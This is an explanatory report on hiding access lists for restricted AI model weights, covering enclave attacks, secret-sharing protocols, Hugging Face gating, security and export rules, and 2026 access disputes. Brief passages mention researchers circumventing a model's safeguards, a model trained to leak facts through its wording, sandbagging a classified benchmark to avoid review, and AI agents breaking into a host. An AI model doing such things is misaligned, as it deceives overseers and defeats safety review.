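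Estimates of the throughput lost in ordinary use vary. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that a correctly configured system on NVIDIA's B200 processors lost only a few per cent. A paper on Phala's website reports losses on the newer B300 of 13 to 22 per cent for dense models, which use all their parameters for every word fragment, and up to 25 per cent for mixture-of-experts models. Most developers could accept any of these losses for a model whose weights they were unwilling to hand over.

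In August 2026, Google let outsiders test one of its models in an enclave, in a pilot designed so that neither side had to give the other its secrets (Google DeepMind, 2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. *Double Blind Evals* says that agreeing contracts and reviewing code had replaced computing time as the main obstacle. The pilot is good evidence that an enclave can serve two parties who keep secrets from each other, but it did not involve a hidden list, since everyone knew who was taking part.

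### What happens if someone breaks the enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference abstract, calls the underlying technology ready for production. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is more cautious. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says that enclaves add a significant layer of defence, but that they have vulnerabilities, lack security certifications and cannot secure an entire system on their own.

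Breckenridge and colleagues summarise the recent attacks. Some recover secrets by counting the instructions a program executes or by noticing when the same data produces the same encrypted value. Others forge attestations on AMD's enclaves or let the software that manages virtual machines read and change the contents of Intel's enclaves. In a physical attack, someone places a device between the processor and its memory and extracts the key that signs attestations. Breckenridge and colleagues consider this practical and say it completely invalidates the attestation.

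The vendors say their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks. That may satisfy a customer who rents a machine from a reputable cloud company and mainly fears other customers. Breckenridge and colleagues make the same assumption for their own system. The assumption suits an access list poorly, because the list-keeper wants to keep the list from the host, which may own the building and the machine. With a stolen attestation key, the host could run an ordinary program, certify it as the approved enclave, and receive both the list and the weight key in readable form, whereas a host that checks BBS credentials has no list to extract.

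The list-keeper can reduce the damage by insisting on an enclave in a third company's data centre, refusing attestations from chips that are outdated or configured in risky ways, and loading the list only for a few hours each week. It can also replace the names with random 128-bit numbers. If someone broke the enclave, this would help to protect the members' identities but would not protect the weight key.

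### Vetting applicants in an enclave

Breckenridge and colleagues built πCreds to establish facts about someone from private documents, a step that comes before access control. An applicant logs in to approved sources, such as a bank or an online shop, through an enclave. A language model inside the enclave reads the documents under a published prompt, and the enclave signs the conclusion. One example is a credential for knowing a lot about espresso machines, based on years of purchases that nobody else sees. The prototype uses an Intel enclave with an NVIDIA H100 and can read financial, health, email and software records.

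A list-keeper could ask laboratories for a credential of this kind, such as one confirming that their security reports describe no unresolved break-in. The laboratories would not have to hand over the reports, so the list-keeper would have less sensitive material to protect.

Genuine documents can still mislead. An applicant can buy espresso equipment to appear knowledgeable about coffee, and in tests on real Amazon records, spending a modest amount noticeably changed the model's score. A front company seeking a valuable model could spend far more. The language model's supplier can also train it to hide private facts in the wording of its conclusions, though restricting the output to yes or no limits the leak to one bit per answer. Credentials from a compromised enclave also stay valid after the enclave is repaired. A list-keeper should probably treat any credential of this kind as one piece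 of evidence and leave the decision to a person.

### Splitting the list among servers

Splitting the list across several servers avoids depending on a chip manufacturer. In *Secure Distributed Membership Tests via Secret Sharing*, Zage, Xu and colleagues (2015) imagine five companies that want to pool a list of hostile internet addresses without letting any one company read it.

The list-keeper can split each entry between two servers using a line, as it would split an opening key. If the entry is 9 and the line is 9 + 5*z*, the first server gets the value at *z* = 1, which is 14, and the second gets the value at *z* = 2, which is 19. Combining the two values recovers the entry, since 2 × 14 − 19 = 9.

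To check whether 9 is on the list, the first server picks a random number, 6, and sends the second server two numbers, 2 × 14 + 6 = 34 and 9 + 6 = 15. The second server subtracts its own 19 from 34 and also gets 15, so the answer is yes. The servers repeat this for every entry, with a different random number each time. The messages grow with the length of the list, but for 100 entries they are only a few kilobytes.

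The second server can learn about the entries on its own, although Zage and colleagues conclude that a server acting alone learns nothing about them. Suppose another entry is 4, and the first server hides it by adding the random number 10. The second server compares 4 + 10 = 14 with 9 + 10 = 19, so it can calculate that this entry is 5 less than the number in the query. After one query, it has the difference between every entry and that number. If the entries are hashed names, it can try each plausible name as the one in the query and check whether the differences give the hashes of 99 other plausible names. Only the right guess is likely to fit, and it reveals the whole list.

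The paper does acknowledge that the first and last servers could collude to recover everything, and proposes moving the arithmetic into exponents so that they would get *g*^9 instead of 9. But they could still compute *g*^*x* for every plausible name, which takes under two minutes for a million names at a tenth of a millisecond each. Both weaknesses are much less serious if the list contains random numbers instead of names.

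### Splitting the question

Zage and colleagues' protocol reveals to the first server which name it is looking up. Function secret sharing avoids this by letting the requester split its query between the servers. *Private Access Control for Function Secret Sharing*, by Servan-Schreiber, Beyzerov and colleagues, adds a way to check that the requester is entitled to make the query.

A simplified version shows how two servers could approve a member without learning which one it is. Three members have the secret keys 3, 5 and 7. Both servers store the matching public keys, 2^3 = 8, 2^5 = 9 and 2^7 = 13 modulo 23. The second member represents its choice of key as (0, 1, 0). It splits this into two sets of random-looking numbers, (4, 3, 6) for server A and (7, 9, 5) for server B, which add up to (0, 1, 0) modulo 11. The sums use modulo 11 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23. The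 member also splits its secret key, 5, into 1 for A and 4 for B.

Server A raises the public keys to the powers it received and multiplies the results to get 8^4 × 9^3 × 13^6 = 8. It divides this by 2^1 and gets 4. Server B computes 8^7 × 9^9 × 13^5 = 4 and divides 2^4 by this result, which also gives 4. The two servers' final results match only if the requester knows the secret key for what it selected. An outsider could cheat by selecting nothing and using 0 as its key, so the servers also check that all the selection numbers add up to 1. A's total is 2 and B's is 10, which makes 12, or 1 modulo 11.

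As with a host and a separate log service, each server could hold half of the weight key and send it after a successful check. To remove a member, the list-keeper deletes one public key from both servers, and the other members don't have to change anything. As with ring signatures, the public keys must be new and untraceable. If the servers collude, they can see which public key each request used and recover the weight key, but they still don't have the members' names.

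In the designs by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, the servers exchange a single message and do not have to contact the requester again, so a dishonest server cannot learn more by experimenting. For anonymous messaging, the designs need 50 to 70 times less computation for access control than earlier systems. In private databases of at least 500,000 items, adding access control multiplied the processing required by 1.5 to 3. The simplified check needs about 100 exponentiations per server for 100 members, which takes roughly ten milliseconds.

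### Who could run the second server

Two servers rented from the same cloud company offer little protection, because its staff can access both. Renting from two companies under the same government is only slightly better if one court order can cover both.

If the developer only wants to hide the list from the host, it can run the second server itself, since it already knows who is approved and has no reason to help the host find out. The developer would learn which member is asking if it ran an ordinary key broker, but not if the question is split between the two servers. Members would still have to trust the developer not to combine its records with the host's.

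Members who do not trust the developer that far need an outside body. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute are plausible candidates because they have already worked with a developer's confidential model. OpenMined names several public bodies in Europe that need secure access to models for their own evaluations, including the EU's AI Office, France's INESIA and Spain's AESIA. A public institute has a reputation to lose and does not compete with the members for customers. But some members may be more worried about a government than about the host, and a laboratory in one country may object to a server run by another country.

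Evaluating a model for a few weeks is also very different from running a service that has to respond at any hour. With two servers, nobody can obtain the key if either one fails. Adding a third would allow any two to approve a request, but it would also add another organisation that could be persuaded or ordered to collude, or be hacked.

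## 2023 to 2025: gated weights and the rules on recording who has them

The best-known releases of weights to approved users relied on application forms and ordinary accounts, so the company distributing the files could see who requested them.

### Meta's application form

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. Academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta considered each application separately. A week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. VICE reported that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers.

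That June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive that the company's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal (quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Stricter vetting might have helped, but the risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with 100 recipients and 63 per cent with 1,000.

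### Gated repositories on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets developers put a similar form in front of their models. Its *Gated models* says applicants must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the model's author, who can also ask for other details, such as their company, country and intended use. By default, the platform approves every applicant immediately, so the gate collects applicants' details but doesn't restrict access. An author who wants to choose the recipients must switch to manual approval.

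The author sees lists of pending, accepted and rejected applicants, and can download a file with each person's name, email address, status and time of application. Hugging Face can see the same information, including who was refused access, because it stores the lists and enforces the author's decisions. Hugging Face's older page *Gated datasets* states that the contact information is "stored in a database".

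Within the developer's own organisation, anyone with a token that allows changes to the repository can retrieve the access lists automatically. Someone who steals a token meant for uploading model files can therefore also get the lists. If an organisation owns the model, Hugging Face by default also emails notices of new access requests to the organisation's first five administrators.

Hugging Face grants access to individual users, not to organisations. A developer that approves 100 laboratories therefore holds a list of their employees, which is more useful for phishing than a list of institutions. The developer also has to remove people who change jobs.

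Authors can withdraw access at any time without notice, and a rejected user cannot apply again. A newer version of Hugging Face's *Gated models* adds a "reset", which ends the user's access but lets them apply again.

Organisations can group several models behind one access request form. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* says that one approval covers everything in the group, including models added later. Someone approved for a harmless model could therefore obtain a dangerous one added later without another check, so developers should keep restricted models out of such groups.

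For the initial release of Llama 2, Meta took access requests on its own website. Hugging Face describes how a developer can do this. The developer asks applicants for their Hugging Face usernames and then approves those accounts with a script, so Hugging Face doesn't need to receive the rest of the application.

A developer could hide more by asking each laboratory to open an account with a random username and a new email address, if the platform's terms allow it. The host would then have 100 meaningless usernames. But it could still see network addresses, which Hugging Face already uses to enforce an optional ban on downloads from the EU.

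### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights mainly concerns theft from developers. It lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and says that attackers have already used the vast majority of them. Several methods depend on bribing, threatening or deceiving someone with access. Attackers need not reveal who they work for, and can pretend to represent a cause that person supports. If they obtained a list of people with access, they would know whom to approach.

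Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, the report defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures for controlling access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account reached the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Logs that nobody can edit, monitoring of copies, frequent removal of unneeded permissions |
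| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores, limits on the number of people with access, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Logs protected by hardware, automatic alerts |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. For SL3, it suggested that at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

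One of RAND's suggested output limits is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to extract a terabyte, whereas an approved member in the example downloads it in just over two hours. Delivering the weights therefore gives up one of the main protections RAND recommends. Even if only 20 people at each of the 100 members could copy the weights, that would be 2,000 people.

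RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights at SL3, which rules out an outside host that stores them in readable form. A host that stores only encrypted weights and has no key fits the advice better, especially since RAND allows cloud storage at this level if the machines are not shared with other customers.

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, RAND's later catalogue of security controls, recommends encrypting weights, storing them on secure servers and restricting access by role. Its full list adds a central inventory of models in use. None of these controls requires an outside host to know a recipient's name. A credential that reveals only the role "approved laboratory" could support access by role, although the catalogue does not discuss anonymous users. The catalogue also recommends checking weights with hashes and digital signatures, which would let a member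 confirm that a file fetched through a relay is genuine.

### The EU's Code of Practice

RAND's advice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice or in other appropriate ways. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

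The Code's security measures, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply until the provider publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. The measures therefore seem to cover weights that a provider has given only to approved organisations. Models less capable than one that anyone can already download are exempt.

A provider that signs the Code must keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". It must also authorise only the people and software that need access, and check those authorisations at least every six months. The Code leaves it unclear whether the registry must include members' own machines. If so, the registry will be more useful to a thief than the access list, because it will show where each copy is.

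The Code does not require the host to keep the registry, so the developer could keep it and have members report their copies directly. The developer could not compile it from anonymous download records, because it would know who was approved but not who had downloaded the weights. The Code allows alternative measures that achieve the same objective, in this case accountability for every copy. A developer could argue that an encrypted log that an auditor can open when necessary meets this objective, but it would have to justify that choice to the EU's AI Office.

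The Code also requires providers to keep documentation of a model's design, evaluations and safety mitigations for ten years. It sets no retention period for old registry entries.

### NIST's controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily or under contract. Its account-management control requires an organisation to specify its authorised users and to tell account managers, within a period the organisation sets, when someone no longer needs access. Audit records must establish the "identity of any individuals, subjects, or objects/entities associated with the event", and the organisation decides how long to keep them.

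Another control requires organisations to identify outside users uniquely. An unlinkable request appears not to meet this requirement if the host is responsible for identifying users. If the developer is responsible, it can keep the names and give the host only a code for each member. The log would then show that member 41 downloaded the weights, and the developer could look up the name. For unlinkable requests, an encrypted name in the log could serve the same purpose, if the assessor accepted it.

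NIST's control on outside users has an optional addition that calls for measures to separate people's identities from the systems they use, so NIST does not treat hidden identities as inherently insecure. This could support a developer's case for hiding the access list from the host, but the developer would still have to keep the records it needs.

### US export rules

The US Export Administration Regulations make exporters responsible for knowing where restricted goods, software and technology go. The regulations apply to unpublished model weights but generally not to published ones. Exporters must check recipients against government lists, such as the Entity List of restricted organisations, and keep records of their exports for five years. Separate rules on financial and trade sanctions require records of the transactions they cover to be kept for ten years.

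The developer can do these checks before approving a member, but a host that sends readable weights abroad may itself be an exporter. The official guidance includes the instruction "Do not self-blind", meaning that companies must not cut off information about customers that would normally reach them. A host that deliberately chose not to know its customers might find that hard to defend, even if the developer had promised to check everyone.

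Encryption can help to avoid this. Under the regulations, sending unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if all of these conditions hold:

- It stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, using an approved or equally effective method.
- No third party receives the means to decrypt it.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo.

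Giving someone the key in order to release the technology requires the same authorisation as giving them the readable file. The developer could therefore check each recipient and deliver the keys itself, while the host distributes the encrypted weights. If the developer hired another company to run the key broker, that third party would have the means to decrypt, and the exemption might no longer apply. It is unclear whether half a key would count as the means to decrypt.

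In January 2025, the US government issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for certain companies based in the United States and allied countries. A licence application names the recipient, so the government would have known much of the access list. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The general export rules remain, and the government can still restrict individual models by letter, as it did in 2026.

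### The California and New York laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. If a developer removes confidential details from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. A developer that removed a description of its access controls might therefore have to keep that description, but the Act does not require a register of approved recipients.

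New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If stolen weights cause a reportable incident, the developer will therefore want to identify their source quickly, although the 72-hour deadline does not apply to removing a member.

| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Must someone know the recipient's name? | Must the host know it? | How long must records be kept? | How quickly must access end? |
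|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force, but voluntary | Yes for authorised people; unclear for outside organisations | No | No period for the registry | No deadline; review at least every six months |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Mandatory for US federal systems | Yes | Not if the developer manages the accounts | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |
| US export rules | In force | Yes, in practice, for exports | Only if it is an exporter | Five years | Before any further export that a new restriction forbids |
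| 2025 rule on weights | Not enforced; rescission announced | Yes, for licensed exports | Not specified | Five years, under the general rules | When the authorisation ends |
| California law | In force | Not addressed | Not addressed | Five years for full versions of edited documents | Not addressed |
| New York law | From 1 January 2027 | Not addressed | Not addressed | No period for recipients' names | Not addressed |

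### Would a hidden list comply?

On a plain reading, none of these rules prevents a developer from hiding the access list from a host that stores only encrypted weights, as long as the developer and the auditor can read the list. But the developer must still be able to produce the required records, and some of the cryptographic methods make this difficult.

If the developer encrypts the file key separately for each member, it knows who can decrypt the weights. It can then record an export to each foreign member, even if that member never downloads the file. With Chaum's blindly signed tokens, the developer could not show an inspector when a particular laboratory received the weights unless that laboratory helped. An encrypted log solves this because the auditor can recover the laboratory's name and the date.

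The log has to remain readable for as long as the law requires. Destroying the opening key after two years would protect members' privacy, but it would also destroy export records that the developer must keep for five years. The developer could keep a separate export record and still destroy the key, but that record would need the same protection as the access list.

Sudden restrictions are harder to handle with short-lived credentials alone. If the government adds a laboratory to the Entity List on a Tuesday, a credential that lasts until Sunday could let the laboratory obtain the weights illegally. The developer must therefore also stop its key broker from sending that laboratory any more keys.

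### Hiding the list by procedure

A developer can also hide the list without special cryptography by limiting what each person knows. This is cheaper and easier to explain to an auditor, but it depends on people following the rules.

**Code names.** The developer gives each member a random code and keeps the table that links codes to names. The host sees only the codes. Whoever keeps the table can identify every member, as can administrators of the computer that stores it and anyone who can restore its backups. The host's network and accounts staff may also recognise a member by its address or payment.

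A terabyte fits on a portable drive, so the developer could also collect 100 encrypted copies from the host and mail them to members itself. The host would never see a member's network address, but the developer's dispatch staff and the courier would see where the drives went. If the developer used several couriers, no single courier would see every delivery address.

If the developer hires one company to both vet applicants and host the weights, one team can check applicants and pass only codes to another team that delivers the files. This hides the list from the delivery team but not from the vetting team, senior managers or administrators with access to both systems. A court order to the company would also cover both teams' records. Using two companies is safer. Meta split the jobs this way for Llama 2, but the host could still identify people on the list from their usernames and email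 addresses.

RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, and a developer can apply the same rule to the access list. Like dividing a signing key among several offices, this protects against false approvals but exposes the names to more people. Suppose that each approver has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt in a given year, independently of the other. Requiring two approvers instead of one cuts the chance that they could add a false name from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, because both would have to be corrupt, but raises the chance that at least one could leak the list from 1 per cent to almost 2 per cent.

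The second approver does not always need to see the laboratory's name. One person could check the laboratory's identity while the other reviews a security report with the identifying details removed. A distinctive building or research project described in the report might still reveal which laboratory it is.

Software companies sometimes deposit source code with an independent escrow agent, who releases it to customers if the company fails. A developer could similarly deposit the table of code names with a law firm or escrow company and agree on when an auditor may see it. The deposited copy preserves the evidence if the developer later loses or alters its own. But the agent's staff can read the table, and a court can order the agent to produce it.

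The developer can reduce that risk by encrypting the table with the auditor's public key before depositing it. The agent then can't read the table, and the auditor, which can decrypt it, has no copy, so someone would have to corrupt both to obtain the list from them. The developer's staff can still read the original, and the auditor's staff can read the whole table once the agent releases it. The developer should therefore encrypt each entry separately, so that if an investigation concerns only one member, the agent can release that entry and keep the other 99.

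## 2026: approved lists for restricted models

In 2026, access lists for AI models became the subject of public dispute. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all helped decide which organisations could use certain powerful models. Their programmes gave access to hosted models, not copies of the weights, so they are not deployments of the cryptographic methods. They do show how people draw up, share and leak such lists, which would matter just as much for access to weights.

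### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. In *Project Glasswing*, the company named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentioned more than 40 other organisations without naming them. In June it added about 150 more and named none of them. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so Anthropic had to know who they were.

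Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On its own service, Anthropic both keeps the list and runs the model, so there is no separate host to hide the list from. A cloud company, however, can see which of its customers use the model.

An anonymous credential would help Glasswing partners less than it would help a laboratory that downloads the weights and keeps its inputs on its own machines. The partners use the model to scan their own software, and anyone who can read a bank's source code as it arrives can probably tell which bank wrote it. To stay anonymous, a partner would also need an enclave that hides its inputs from the cloud company.

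Operators also have reasons to keep records that link a customer's requests. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, in June and required customers using it to let the company retain their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic would find it harder to notice someone spreading an attack over many sessions if it could not link the requests.

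### How the names came out

The press named some of the 150 organizations almost immediately. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the new partners included Okta, Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A day before Anthropic announced the expansion, a European Commission spokesperson publicly confirmed that the company had invited ENISA, according to an AFP report in Japan Today (2026).

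However, an invited organisation may not have access yet. A month later, another Commission spokesperson said the EU was looking forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos through Glasswing (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). A leaked list can therefore be wrong about who has the model, and may draw thieves to an organisation that doesn't have it.

Partners can also reveal their access through what they do with the model. Palo Alto Networks, one of the launch partners, issued five times as many patches as usual in its first regular release after joining. A security executive quoted by SC Media advised companies to prepare for a similar surge from the new partners. An outsider could guess that a software maker has joined if it suddenly issues many more patches. This is weak evidence, since the company may have bought better tools, but no access-control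 system can hide it.

None of these disclosures required anyone to break into a server, so hiding the list from the server would not have prevented them. The number of names each person knows matters more. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone at a given partner reveals its membership, then with 150 partners the chance that at least one name comes out is about 95 per cent, but the expected number is only three. One person with the complete list can reveal all 150. The Financial Times named five, which would be consistent with leaks from individual partners or from someone with the complete list.

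Keeping the list secret may also matter less as the programme grows. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need the most advanced cyber capabilities. A thief would learn very little from finding a company on a list that long.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. His main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter and quoted it in a report carried by Business Standard.

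The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's own foreign employees. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, saying less capable models could find the same flaws.

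Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons: the order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Names, email addresses, payment cards and network addresses do not establish a customer's citizenship. For example, a French engineer in Chicago connects from the same network addresses as her American colleagues.

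Credentials with a nationality attribute would have solved the technical part of this by letting users prove that they were American without revealing their names. But somebody would have had to check their documents first, because cryptography cannot establish a person's nationality by itself. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking even 100 million of them at ten minutes each would keep about 8,000 staff busy for a year. At the same rate, one person could check 20 people at each of 100 approved laboratories in about eight weeks.

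A developer releasing weights to a short list of researchers could therefore feasibly record their nationalities in advance, and the order is a good reason to do so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls of this kind. However, the list-keeper would then hold every approved researcher's nationality, which is itself sensitive.

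If the list-keeper has left nationality out of its credentials, a host that accepts them anonymously must refuse either everyone or nobody, the same choice Anthropic faced. The list-keeper itself knows which members are foreign organisations and can revoke their credentials by the methods already described, but it can't tell which employees of an American laboratory are foreign.

If the members had downloaded the weights, the developer could only have stopped new downloads and told the members to keep foreign staff away from their existing copies.

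The legal basis of the June order was also disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had treated remote use of a hosted model as an export, although its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that it was not. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. An order about downloaded weights would be harder to challenge on this ground, because giving someone the file is a transfer in the ordinary sense.

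### Annex A

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "entities identified in Annex A", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained blocked. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

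This made the check much easier, because Anthropic now only had to find out whether each user's employer was on a list, instead of establishing each user's nationality.

The government appears not to have published the annex. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that letters of this type, which tell a particular company that it needs a licence, normally stay private. But Lutnick sent this one on a Friday afternoon, and Semafor was quoting from it by 6:30 that evening. Neither Semafor nor Axios, which also saw the letter, printed the names in the annex.

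The Commerce Department decided who was on the list, and Anthropic needed the list to restore access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a spokesperson saying the company was working to "provision the approved set". Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so Anthropic had to be ready to act on new versions.

An outside host would not have needed the annex. The department could have sent it to Anthropic, which could have issued credentials to the listed organisations, and the host would have needed only Anthropic's public key to check them. The same arrangement would work for weights if the government accepted the developer's records as proof of compliance. But the government would hold a readable copy of the list from the start, so the developer would no longer control who saw it.

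The annex was needed for only four days, because the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick confirmed the decision in a post on X (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, and Axios noted that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again.

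### When officials need the names

Semafor also reported that US officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. The concern reportedly involved a South Korean telecommunications company. To raise it, an official had to know the company's name and look into its business, because a count of partners or a list of countries would not have been enough.

Anthropic could have hidden its list from a host and still shown it to the government. Hiding it from the government as well would have interfered with the government's review. Even a credential certifying "no close links to China" would require someone to decide how close is too close, and that person would need the company's name.

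Private set intersection offers a partial compromise. It would let the government compare its secret list of companies of concern with the developer's secret access list, revealing only the names that appear on both. The comparison would miss companies whose foreign links nobody had yet investigated, and these may matter more than the ones officials already suspect.

In practice, the government got the names of those given access. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because they thought it had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to the Miami Herald. When OpenAI released the model to a first group of partners on 26 June, it said it had shared their participation with the government.

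It is less certain whether the government continued to approve partners individually. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited anonymous sources who said future programmes would need explicit government approval for each partner. One said Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official denied this, saying decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

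The denial is consistent with the president's executive order of 2 June, which made cooperation voluntary. It is hard to reconcile with Annex A, in which a cabinet secretary approved organisations by name, but that annex was part of an export order that had since been lifted. Most of the evidence of individual approvals after the order was lifted comes from anonymous sources.

### Secret criteria and secret names

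The executive order asked for a framework under which developers would "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, as quoted in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

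People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it did not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. They did not know who the trusted partners would be, or whether foreign governments could qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be among the things American companies want most.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They complained that officials had shown it to selected large companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The large companies could therefore prepare for a review whose requirements everyone else had to guess.

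This complaint is about secret criteria, but the security case for secrecy mostly concerns names, because a published list of partners helps a thief choose a target. Publishing the criteria, such as a rule that partners must run an isolated network and vet their staff, would not identify any partner. The rule also still works when everyone knows it, because an applicant has to build the network to comply.

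The case for keeping some of the tests secret is stronger. The executive order classifies the benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid a review, and the questions might also describe useful attacks. Similarly, a front company that knew how officials look for hidden owners could prepare its paperwork accordingly. These are reasons to withhold particular questions and investigative methods, but not to prevent a rejected company from learning which requirement it failed.

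The government could allow some scrutiny without publishing the names or the criteria. Before considering any applications, it could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full criteria. If a rejected company went to court, a judge could privately check the criteria against the commitment and confirm that officials had not changed them to exclude that company. The commitment would not show whether the criteria were fair or whether officials had applied them equally. To check for equal application, an auditor would need both the criteria and the names in order to compare the rejected company with approved ones.

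Totals like those Anthropic gave for its new partners can also help, but the categories have to be broad, because an entry such as "one water company in Iceland" would effectively identify the company.

The framework reportedly also calls for detailed logs of who has access to a model during a 30-day government review, when the model would be kept in a high-security environment. Logs with encrypted names that an auditor can decrypt might satisfy this requirement, or officials might insist on readable names. Without the text, a developer outside the briefings cannot find out which kind of log is required.

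Later developments have so far dealt with other matters. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board committees to review their compliance by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors are to monitor the safety of the models. A developer could also ask its auditor to examine how it chooses and protects its partners, but the reported milestones do not require this.

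### The break-in at Hugging Face and its sale

Two events at Hugging Face are more directly relevant to weights, because the company hosts gated models. The first was the break-in by AI agents in July. In the disclosure described earlier, the company left open whether the agents had reached partner or customer data.

The names and email addresses of people approved for gated models would presumably count as customer data, so the disclosure left open whether access lists had leaked. Hugging Face needed those names only because its system checks ordinary user accounts.

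Hiding the list from the host could have made more difference in this event than in any other in 2026. If a developer had used BBS credentials, an intruder who copied the host's storage would have found a public key and no list. With Signal's design, the intruder would have found encrypted entries. An intruder who kept watching could still have collected the network addresses of members who were downloading at the time, unless those members used a relay.

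Keeping the readable list off the platform also protects the names if someone steals the developer's access token. The thief may still be able to download the model with that token, unless the developer has encrypted the weights and kept the key elsewhere.

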